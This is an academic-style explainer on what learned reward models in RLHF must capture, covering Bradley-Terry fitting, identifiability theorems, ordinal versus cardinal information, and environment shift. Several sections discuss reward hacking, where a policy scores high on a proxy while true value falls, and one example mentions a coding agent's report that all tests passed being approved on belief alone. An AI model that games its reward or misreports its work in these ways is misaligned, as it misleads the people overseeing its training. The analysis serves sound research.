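# What a learned reward model must capture to rank AI behaviours correctly

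## What a reward model is and what is in dispute

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a piece of AI behaviour, such as an answer to a question or a series of movements by a robot, and returns a single number, meant to be higher for better behaviour. Developers use reward models where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. The number stands in for human judgement during training, when a system may need thousands of hours of practice, more than people could mark. Training a system this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with much of ChatGPT's success. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw language model into an assistant, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program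 can check.

Researchers disagree about how much a reward model must capture. Some think it needs only enough to tell which of two behaviours is better. Others think this comparison often depends on things outside the behaviour itself, which the model must also capture.

### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the modern form of the method and applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded it. Each judgement took three to five seconds. One neural network learned to score behaviour in a way that predicted these judgements, and a second, which chose the system's actions, learned by trial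 and error to get high scores. The judging and the training of both networks ran at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as the system improved. They gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

The network that acts is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible behaviour. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The contractors' clips were fragments of trajectories, and the contractors' recorded choices are called preference data.

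With language models, the behaviour is usually a whole answer. A developer samples two or more answers to the same prompt, has a person or another model pick the better one, and fits a reward model to many such choices. The reward model usually begins as a language model too. In the standard design Lambert describes, the developer adds a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the language model learned from its training text, which may include a lot about the world that the comparisons never covered.

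Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If behaviours $i$ and $j$ have rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the chance that an evaluator prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+0.368)$, or about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives $1/(1+0.135)$, or about 88 percent. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 100 to every reward does not change the predictions. Gaps also add up, so if evaluators prefer answer A to B and B to C, each 73 percent of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Christiano and colleagues likened this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that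 one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the average loss over the whole dataset, where the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the evaluator's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer one point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

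The formula depends on substantial assumptions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one set that leads to it: every answer has a fixed underlying value, each annotator misjudges that value by some personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people still make some mistakes even when the gap in value is large.

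### Choosing and training with the score

The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the answer with 0.7. Scores of 70, 3, 5 and 2 would have led to the same choice. Best-of-N thus runs on ordinal information, which tells which behaviour is better and nothing about by how much. The policy itself stays as it was. (A developer who goes on to train the policy on the winning answers is doing what Lambert and others call rejection sampling.)

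Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It repeatedly samples answers, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that score well. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer drawn from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy at the start. The second term is a penalty for drift. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Because the objective averages scores, it draws on cardinal information as well, that is, on how the gaps between behaviours compare.

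Developers add the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for the true reward, the score a behaviour would get from what people actually value. Nobody can measure the true reward directly. Behaviour that scores high on the reward model and low on the true reward is known as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, across all policies, including those that act partly at random, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward gives everything the same score. Almost every proxy therefore leaves some room for hacking, and the practical question is how soon hacking appears in training.

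Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a method that others have since copied. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators, so that they could compute the true reward of any output. They then trained smaller proxies on comparisons labelled by the gold model and optimised against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-N, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). That curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. They chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at N = 60,000.

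*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the turning point to the amount of preference data. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more true reward and risks reward hacking. More data raises this ceiling on the gain only slowly. Doubling the ceiling would take roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons.

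In both experiments, the gold model receives the same text as the proxy and nothing else. The experiments therefore show what goes wrong when a reward model imperfectly learns a standard that can be applied using the text alone. They do not test cases where an evaluator lacks a crucial fact or an action's effects show up only later, and these cases bear directly on the dispute.

### Two answers

On the narrow view, a reward model need only put behaviours in the right order. Sun and colleagues allow the learned score to be any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward, because optimising it still selects the same best response. This view has strong reasons behind it, since the score is used to choose between behaviours, and a model that always ranks the better one higher will choose well whatever else it leaves out. The requirement is also modest, and developers can test it by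 measuring ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the better behaviour higher. Elo ratings lend the view some support, as they predict chess results quite well without any information about openings or endgames.

An Elo rating, though, summarises games that the player has already played. Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard that compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In an ordinary reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. The answers that a policy will produce during training don't appear at all, so the reward model has to score them from their properties. A model that relies on the wrong properties may still fit the existing comparisons.

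According to the broad answer, the right order often depends on facts, consequences and beliefs, so the reward model must represent these in some form. Facts matter when two replies about the maximum daily dose of a medicine are alike in tone and length but give different figures. Which reply is better depends on pharmacology and cannot be judged from the wording. Consequences matter when an AI agent in a web shop can click one button to save the basket and another to place the order. Beliefs matter when a coding agent reports that all tests passed and an evaluator approves the report because she believes it. Without the relevant information, a reward model can only rank such cases by chance or by a spurious feature, which is a property that goes with good behaviour in the training data but does not make behaviour good. A confident tone could be such a feature.

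For actions with consequences, the obvious supplement is a world model, a learned model that predicts what state of the world follows from an action. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which a world model predicted the results of candidate three-step plans and ranked the plans by those results. The ranking improved because of information about how the actions would change the world, beyond what the actions cost. But the broad answer does not require a reward model to model the whole world. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that a predicted web page helps in choosing an action only to the extent that it distinguishes that action's result from the results of the alternatives. Predicting the complete page can make the one change that matters hard to find among the content that stays the same.

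The two answers are closer than they look. A defender of the narrow one can accept the medicine example and reply that the correct dose matters only because it determines the order, so "get the order right" already covers it. That seems correct as a standard of success. Most of the useful evidence is about what the standard leaves open, which is how a model can meet it on pairs that nobody has labelled, and whether shortcuts are enough or the model has to track what actually makes one behaviour better.

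### Three senses of "capture"

Some of the disagreement is also over what "captures" means. A claim that a reward model captures something can be about the data, the network's internals, or the training signal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that even unlimited comparison data may fit several reward functions. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Evaluators who never make mistakes would make the same choices if the rewards were 0, 1 and 10. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision, as it does here for someone who wants the best of the three answers.

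What a network represents internally is a separate question, which researchers have to answer by looking inside it. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into a large set of features, few of them active at once, that people can often name. *SAFER* (2025) describes using this tool to find safety-related features in a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that developers can trace a score back to a small number of features. Tracing is useful because the presence of a feature does not show how it affects the score. A reward model may hold the correct dose in its weights and still score the two replies by their tone, if tone was enough to fit the comparisons.

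During training, the policy receives only the reward model's scores, so the reward model's knowledge can reach it only through differences between the scores of behaviours the policy actually produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce.

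### Which behaviours the model has to rank

Ranking accuracy is always measured on some set of pairs. Razin and colleagues include the distribution of pairs in their definition, and they warn that accuracy on a standard benchmark may mislead when on-policy behaviour (behaviour drawn from the policy being trained) differs from the benchmark's. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits, so a proxy need not correlate with the true reward elsewhere.

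*Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) compares several robot reward models with human judgements. On visually simple tasks, such as picking up and placing an object, the models agreed with the human ranking on 72 to 77 percent of pairs, and they could often rank clearly different outcomes correctly. But they gave too much weight to signs of progress that merely accompany success in their training data, and too light a penalty to the faults people use to tell acceptable work from unacceptable work.

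Signs of progress may be enough to rank behaviours like those in the data. But training pushes a policy towards whatever scores high, including behaviours that no evaluator has compared, and for those the same signs may no longer indicate success. In a new environment, a familiar action can have a different result, so the correct ranking can reverse. How much a reward model must capture may therefore depend on whether it has to rank the behaviours in its data, those that a trained policy finds, or those that arise in a new environment.

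## What comparisons reveal about the reward

### The case for order alone

The narrow view rests on the fact that any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same best answer. Sun and colleagues turn this into a condition on the learned reward. For any two distinct pairs of prompt and answer, the learned reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r$ must satisfy

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

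The product of the two differences is positive only if they have the same sign, so a learned reward meets the condition when it orders every pair correctly, however much it exaggerates or understates the gaps. The Bradley-Terry model is fitted to predict more than the order, namely how often evaluators will prefer each answer. Correct ranking doesn't require these frequencies to be accurate, just as a neural network can label photographs correctly while being overconfident.

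Nobody observes the true order, so training has to rely on annotators who sometimes get it wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right more often when the gap in true reward is larger. They define order consistency as the probability that the model's order agrees with the annotator's,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat H = a)\big],$$

where $a$ is $+1$ if the annotator prefers the first answer and $-1$ otherwise, and $\hat H$ is the model's prediction of $a$. They prove that a model with high enough order consistency also ranks most pairs correctly by the true reward. The proof needs nearly clean labels, though. If annotators err on 5 percent of pairs, no model will on average agree with more than 95 percent of their labels, and the bound then guarantees the right order on only about 11 percent of pairs. Models can do far better than a worst-case bound, so the experiments carry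 more weight than the proof.

If only the order of the rewards matters, a developer can replace the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier. When an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, the developer labels A a winner and B a loser, and the classifier learns to predict the label of each answer separately. The reward is the classifier's log-odds that an answer is a winner. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$, whereas the classifier estimates the chance that $i$ beats a random opponent. Among answers that face the same opponents, a better one wins more often, so the order of the rewards is preserved, although the sizes of the gaps between them may not be.

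Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, which covered six language models, two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, six levels of label noise and four amounts of data. Existing reward models served as the annotators. The researchers tested one Bradley-Terry network against two classifiers, a network of the same type and a set of decision trees. Each reward model chose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the researchers measured success by the annotating model's score for the chosen answer. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong.

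These results support the narrow view for best-of-500 selection, the use that the runs tested. That selection needs only the order of the answers, so the experiment could not have shown any harm from wrong gaps between their scores.

### When the right order gives the wrong choice

Suppose a task can end in three ways, with true rewards of 0, 6 and 10. Policy A always gets the middle outcome, so its expected reward is 6. Policy B gets the best or the worst outcome with equal chance, so its expected reward is 5, and A is better. Now suppose a reward model gives the three outcomes scores of 0, 2 and 10. It ranks every pair of outcomes correctly, but its average score is 2 for A and 5 for B, so a developer who trusts it will choose B.

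If the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 10, A beats B when the middle outcome scores above 5 and loses when it scores below 5. Knowing only the order of the outcomes isn't enough to rank A and B, because the middle outcome could score anywhere between 0 and 10.

In their work on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues give a general test for this kind of failure. Imagine sorting all possible reward functions into groups, so that two rewards share a group if they would produce exactly the same data. No amount of that data can tell members of a group apart. Then sort the rewards again, this time by the decision that each one leads to. The data suffice for the decision exactly when every group in the first sorting lies wholly inside a group in the second. In symbols, if $f(R)$ is the data that a reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ is the decision that it leads to, the data suffice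 when

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)\quad\text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

In the example, $f$ is the order of the three outcomes, so the rewards (0, 6, 10) and (0, 2, 10) share a group under $f$. Order is enough if $g$ is the choice of the best outcome, because the two rewards also share a group under $g$, but not if $g$ is the choice between A and B, because they then fall into different groups.

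The test also implies that no training method can recover a distinction from comparisons that don't contain it, because anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. A network may still learn the right reward gaps, but only because of its design or earlier training.

### Five kinds of comparison

What the data leave open depends on what evaluators compare and whether they make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues work this out for a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting step by step. In each state $s$ the system takes an action $a$, arrives in a state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The value of a trajectory fragment $\zeta$ is its return,

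$$G(\zeta)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Fragments can begin anywhere, while full trajectories begin in a permitted starting state and run on without end.

A noiseless evaluator always prefers the trajectory with the higher return. A noisy evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\lambda G(\zeta)$ in place of the reward, where $G(\zeta)$ is the return of trajectory $\zeta$. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how reliably the evaluator notices differences in return.

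The fifth kind of data consists of choices between lotteries, such as a sure thing against a coin flip, by an evaluator who always prefers the higher expected return. With unlimited data of each kind, the theorems give these results:

| Data | What stays undetermined | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible transitions | 3.8 |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | $R$ may become $R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, with $\Phi=k$ in every starting state; rewards for unreachable transitions | 3.9 |
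| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale: $R$ may become $cR$ with $c>0$. At most, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero. Also rewards for impossible transitions | 3.10 |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least $cR+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, with $c$ and $\Phi$ as above, and rewards for unreachable transitions; possibly more | 3.11 |
| Choices between lotteries over full trajectories | Exactly $cR+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, with $c$ and $\Phi$ as above, and rewards for unreachable transitions | 3.12 |

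The term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ is known as potential shaping. It pays the system a bonus for entering a state and takes the bonus back when the system leaves. Over a full trajectory these payments cancel, except for the one attached to the starting state:

$$G'(\xi)=G(\xi)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ has the same value $k$ in every starting state, all full trajectories lose the same amount of return, so every comparison between them stays the same. Such a $\Phi$ is harmless as long as the environment does not change. A positive scale factor $c$ is also harmless if the developer only wants to know which policy has the higher expected return.

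Theorem 3.9 assumes that evaluators also compare trajectories with different starting points. For a language model, the starting point is the prompt, and annotators usually compare only answers to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the scores of each prompt's answers would then change none of the comparisons. These constants cancel when a developer compares answers to one prompt, or two policies on the same prompts, but not when someone compares an answer to one prompt with an answer to another.

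What noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal about the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove this with two small examples. In one, a single state offers two actions with rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice gives a return of $1+\gamma$, the same as taking the second once, so a reported tie determines the ratio of the two rewards. In the other, only one transition has a nonzero reward, and any positive value for that reward fits the comparisons equally well.

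The first example shows how rankings can reveal the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose that in the three-outcome task the system could get the middle outcome twice in a row, with $\gamma=0.9$. Under the true rewards this is worth $6+5.4=11.4$, more than the best outcome alone. Under the learned scores it is worth only $2+1.8=3.8$. An evaluator who never makes mistakes and only says which of two options is better could expose the error by comparing two middle outcomes in a row with the best outcome alone.

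Lotteries work in the same way. If the evaluator is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst, the middle outcome lies 60 percent of the way up the scale, at 6. Theorem 3.12 rests on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem, which shows that such choices determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. Ordinary preference data contain few comparisons of this kind, because an annotator who compares two answers to a prompt is comparing two finished outcomes.

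### Why mistakes carry information

It is odd at first sight that an evaluator who makes mistakes reveals more than one who makes none. The explanation is that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rate of mistakes depends on the gap. Rearranging the formula gives

$$G(\zeta_2)-G(\zeta_1)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the share of comparisons that $\zeta_2$ wins. In the three-outcome task with $\lambda=1$, the true rewards imply that the middle outcome beats the worst one 99.75 percent of the time. The learned scores imply 88 percent. In 1,000 comparisons the worst outcome would win two or three times in the first case and about 119 times in the second, so the data would quickly rule the learned scores out. A perfect evaluator would choose the middle outcome 1,000 times in both cases.

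The proof of theorem 3.8 uses the same equation to compare a single step with an empty fragment. Because the empty fragment's return is zero, the log-odds give the step's reward directly. Real annotators do not make this comparison, but the argument shows how much information the assumed mistakes contain. The equation also requires a value for $\lambda$, which describes how reliable the evaluator is. Without it, we can recover the gaps only up to a common scale factor.

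Inferring gaps from mistakes has three weak points, the first of which is the shape of the noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on it. If an evaluator picked the wrong answer 10 percent of the time whatever the gap, their choices would reveal only the order. Even a plausible alternative to Bradley-Terry can change a decision. Sun and colleagues describe a model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, that is like Bradley-Terry except that the noise follows the normal bell curve. Suppose that evaluators prefer B to A 73 percent of the time and C to B 99 percent of the time. From these same choices, Bradley-Terry makes the gap between B and C 4.6 times the gap between A and B, while Thurstone's model makes it 3.8 times. A gamble that gives C with a 19 percent chance and A otherwise is then better than a certain B under Bradley-Terry but worse under Thurstone's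 model.

The theorems also assume that evaluators compare each pair often enough to reveal the exact percentage, whereas in ordinary preference data each pair appears once, so a network has to estimate the percentage from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a Bradley-Terry network recovers the true reward up to a constant, provided that the reward varies smoothly with the features the network receives and that the network fits the data well. But their bound on the error in a reward gap contains the factor $1/(P(1-P))$, which is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 400 for a pair in which one answer wins 99.75 percent of the time. They conclude that evaluators should compare answers of fairly similar quality.

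For learning the order, Sun and colleagues instead favour pairs with a wide gap in quality, because annotators make fewer mistakes on them. In their simplified model, annotators label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly when the answers vary little and 84.3 percent when the variance is ten times as large. They therefore also tried comparing answers to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. These cross-prompt comparisons improved best-of-500 selection, most of all when the answers to each prompt were alike. But the pairs that teach the order most efficiently may be poor ones for learning the size of the gaps, and an experiment that measures only selection will not reveal any such weakness.

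The most serious problem is that the percentages may not measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, the randomness comes from differences between annotators, so the learned gap measures how widely people agree. Almost everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the Bradley-Terry formula produces a large gap, although little is at stake. A choice between two medical treatments may split the annotators evenly and produce a gap of about zero, even when the choice matters a great deal to each of them. The formula equates agreement with strength of preference, and comparisons alone can't show whether that is correct.

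Discarding the share of annotators who preferred each answer appears to do harm. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one Bradley-Terry model on these shares and another on the majority vote alone. The two did about equally well at best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, the majority-vote model soon led to reward hacking, while the model trained on vote shares held up better. We would expect this if selection uses only the order of the answers' rewards and reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. However, the comparison covers only one training dataset and one small policy.

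### A policy that wins most comparisons and is worse

In the three-outcome task, evaluators compared outcomes and the developer then averaged the learned scores. Developers also compare whole policies by letting them compete on the same tasks and fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each policy. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this method ranks the policies in the wrong order even with infinite data.

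In one example, a robot's task has ten subgoals, and its score is the share it completes. The first policy completes all ten with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7; otherwise, each completes none. The third scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average scores are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.85, so the third policy is the best on average. In each comparison, the policy with the higher score wins.

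The second policy beats the steady one whenever it succeeds, which is 70 percent of the time. It wins those comparisons by 0.1 or 0.2 and loses the others by 0.8 or 0.9. Its average margin is $0.7\times0.15-0.3\times0.85=-0.15$, so its average score is 0.15 lower than the steady policy's. The Bradley-Terry ranking still puts it first, because a record of wins and losses doesn't include margins. More data only increases the statistical confidence in this wrong order, and Badithela and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction for uncertainty did not prevent the error.

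Checking the data could have revealed the problem. If ties are broken at random, the second policy beats the steady policy 70 percent of the time, and the steady policy beats the first 70 percent of the time. Differences between Bradley-Terry scores add up, so the second policy should beat the first about 84 percent of the time, but it does so only 70 percent of the time. No set of three Bradley-Terry scores fits all these results, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

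The second policy is better for some purposes, such as winning a single side-by-side trial, since it wins 70 percent of them. The ranking is wrong only as a ranking of average performance, but reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and most people mean average performance when they say that one robot works better than another.

The example concerns robot evaluation, where the scores are available, and Badithela and colleagues sensibly conclude that one should average them directly. They accept that comparisons remain useful where nobody can measure quality, which is the usual situation for reward models. A reward model that scores each attempt separately would avoid the problem if the gaps between its scores were right. But an evaluator who always picks the higher score tells us only that 1 beats 0.9, 0.9 beats 0.8 and 0.8 beats 0. Learned scores of 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would fit those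 choices perfectly and would again rank the steady policy, with an average of 0.15, below the second policy, with 0.7.

Badithela and colleagues also found a reversal in real data from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people compare robots at different sites. After 1,200 trials, Bradley-Terry scores ranked a policy with an average progress of 0.403 above one with 0.459. A method that controls the risk of error later reversed that order with 90 percent confidence. The original ranking could be due to chance in a small sample, so this case is weaker evidence that comparisons favour erratic policies than the constructed example is.

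### Mean and spread

One response is to let the reward model predict how much the value of an answer varies, as well as its average. Fang and colleagues study a model in which the value of each answer follows a bell curve with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The variation might come from differences between annotators. The chance that evaluators prefer the first answer to the second is then

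$$P(1\succ 2)=F\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They prove that comparisons alone cannot fix both quantities. Adding a constant to every mean changes no probability, and neither does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. A mean gap of 1 with little variation looks just like a gap of 10 with ten times the variation.

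These two freedoms make an individual number meaningless. But both keep the order of the means and the ratios of the gaps between them, so the choice between policies A and B would not change. They also preserve a cautious ranking that subtracts a fixed multiple of the spread from the mean.

With few answers, however, the formula leaves more open than these two freedoms. Return to the three outcomes, and suppose that evaluators prefer the middle to the worst 72.6 percent of the time, the best to the middle 65.5 percent, and the best to the worst 84.1 percent. Two quite different sets of values fit all three figures:

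| Outcome | First fit: mean (spread) | Second fit: mean (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 (7.1) | 0 (1.4) |
| Middle | 6 (7.1) | 4.9 (8.0) |
| Best | 10 (7.1) | 10 (9.9) |

In the first fit the middle outcome is worth more than a coin flip between the other two, and in the second it is worth less. Even exact percentages don't show which fit is right, because a smaller gap or a larger spread can produce the same percentage. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the spread is the same for every answer. Comparing more answers would narrow the range of possible fits, since each new answer adds only two unknowns but can be compared with every existing answer.

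Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a different kind of label. For each answer, a judge says whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two probabilities, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at $-1$ and $1$, an answer that clears the lower one 84.1 percent of the time and the higher one half the time has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so its mean is 1 and its spread is 2. With enough of these labels, the two thresholds determine both the mean and the spread without comparisons.

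In the experiments, the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. Without the labels, the predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated, a sign that training had not separated them. Adding the labels weakened the correlation and often raised ranking accuracy. On one dataset, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the reward model trained with the labels scored 80.4 percent on RewardBench, against 71.7 percent for a Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, it scored 58.2 percent and the Bradley-Terry model 59.3 percent. The labels also bring in the judgement of another, often stronger, model, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from separating mean and spread.

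Such labels matter most to a developer who wants to know whether an answer is good enough to use. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry scores cannot provide a trustworthy acceptance threshold because they express only relative preference. Its method predicts a probability for each rating in a fixed set, and a further training step uses labels of good, normal and bad to tie the ratings to absolute quality. That step raised average accuracy on three ranking benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench for all four model sizes. Small and mixed effects on ranking are unsurprising, since pairwise benchmarks don't test whether a model can recognise that both answers are bad.

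### Which rankings order secures

Order alone is enough to choose among finished behaviours whose outcomes the reward model can score, as in best-of-N selection. It is also enough to find the best policy when each action's outcome is certain and nothing restricts the policy, because the best policy then always produces the top-ranked behaviour.

When outcomes vary, their order alone can still settle some comparisons between policies. Policy A has at least as high an average reward as policy B under every increasing transformation of the reward exactly when, for every level of quality, A is at least as likely as B to reach that level or a higher one. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. A policy that completes the whole task 70 percent of the time dominates one that does so 30 percent of the time, so changing the gaps between rewards while preserving their order cannot reverse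 the ranking. Neither the steady robot nor the erratic one dominates the other, since the steady one is more likely to reach 0.8 and the erratic one is more likely to reach 1. The same is true of the sure middle outcome and the coin flip. In such cases, the ranking depends on the size of the gaps, because some order-preserving rewards favour one option and some favour the other.

Even a perfect ranking of the answers to each prompt leaves many of the comparisons that developers care about undecided. A new version of an assistant may do better on most prompts and much worse on a few. Whether it is better overall depends on how large the losses are relative to the gains, so developers need the ratios of the reward gaps between answers. Choices between lotteries reveal these ratios directly, and noisy comparisons reveal them if the assumed noise is right.

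Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, so if the differences between scores are in the right proportions but on the wrong scale, training will move the policy too far or not far enough. Developers can correct the scale by adjusting the coefficient, but this can't correct wrong proportions, such as scores of 0, 2 and 10 where the true rewards are 0, 6 and 10.

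## Using a learned reward in a changed environment

Developers often fit a reward model in one setting and use it in another. For example, a robot may move from a simulator to a warehouse, or a web agent may visit a shop that has rearranged its buttons. Even if people's values stay the same, the same actions may have different results in the new setting, so a reward model that ranked behaviour correctly before the change may rank it wrongly afterwards.

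Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance. The true rewards for these states are 4 and 0, but a reward model has learned -6 and 10. Both pairs average 2, so both rank the action above an alternative that is always worth 1. Then the environment changes, and the action leads to the first state 90 percent of the time. The true average rises to $0.9\times4+0.1\times0=3.6$, while the learned average falls to $0.9\times(-6)+0.1\times10=-4.4$. The reward model now wrongly ranks the action below the alternative.

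### Shaping and redistribution

Some differences between a learned reward and the true one remain harmless even when the effects of actions change. For example, potential shaping adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. These terms cancel from one step to the next along any trajectory, however likely it is, so, as Skalse and colleagues note, potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment.

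The cancellation requires the same discount and the same rule for when a task ends. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, and $\Phi$ is 10 in a hallway and 0 everywhere else in the building. A robot earns an extra 9 for entering the hallway. It loses 10 for leaving one step later, which the discount reduces to 9, so passing through gains nothing. If the new environment uses $\gamma=0.5$, the robot still earns 9 for entering, but the discount reduces the loss for leaving to 5. If the task now ends in the hallway, the robot keeps all 9.

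The rewards of -6 and 10 result from a different change, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ is the successor state, the one that the action leads to. Redistribution moves reward between the possible successor states and preserves the average:

$$\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s').$$

Here $\tau(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The average depends on these probabilities, so a redistribution that makes no difference in one environment can make a large difference in another.

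Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows how large. Let $R_1$ be the true reward, $\tau_1$ the transition probabilities in training and $\tau_2$ those in the new environment. For any function $\mathcal{L}(s,a)$, there is a reward $R_2$, produced from $R_1$ by redistribution under $\tau_1$, such that

$$\sum_{s'}\tau_2(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')=\mathcal{L}(s,a)$$

for every state and action at which $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ differ. In other words, the learned averages in the new environment could be anything at all.

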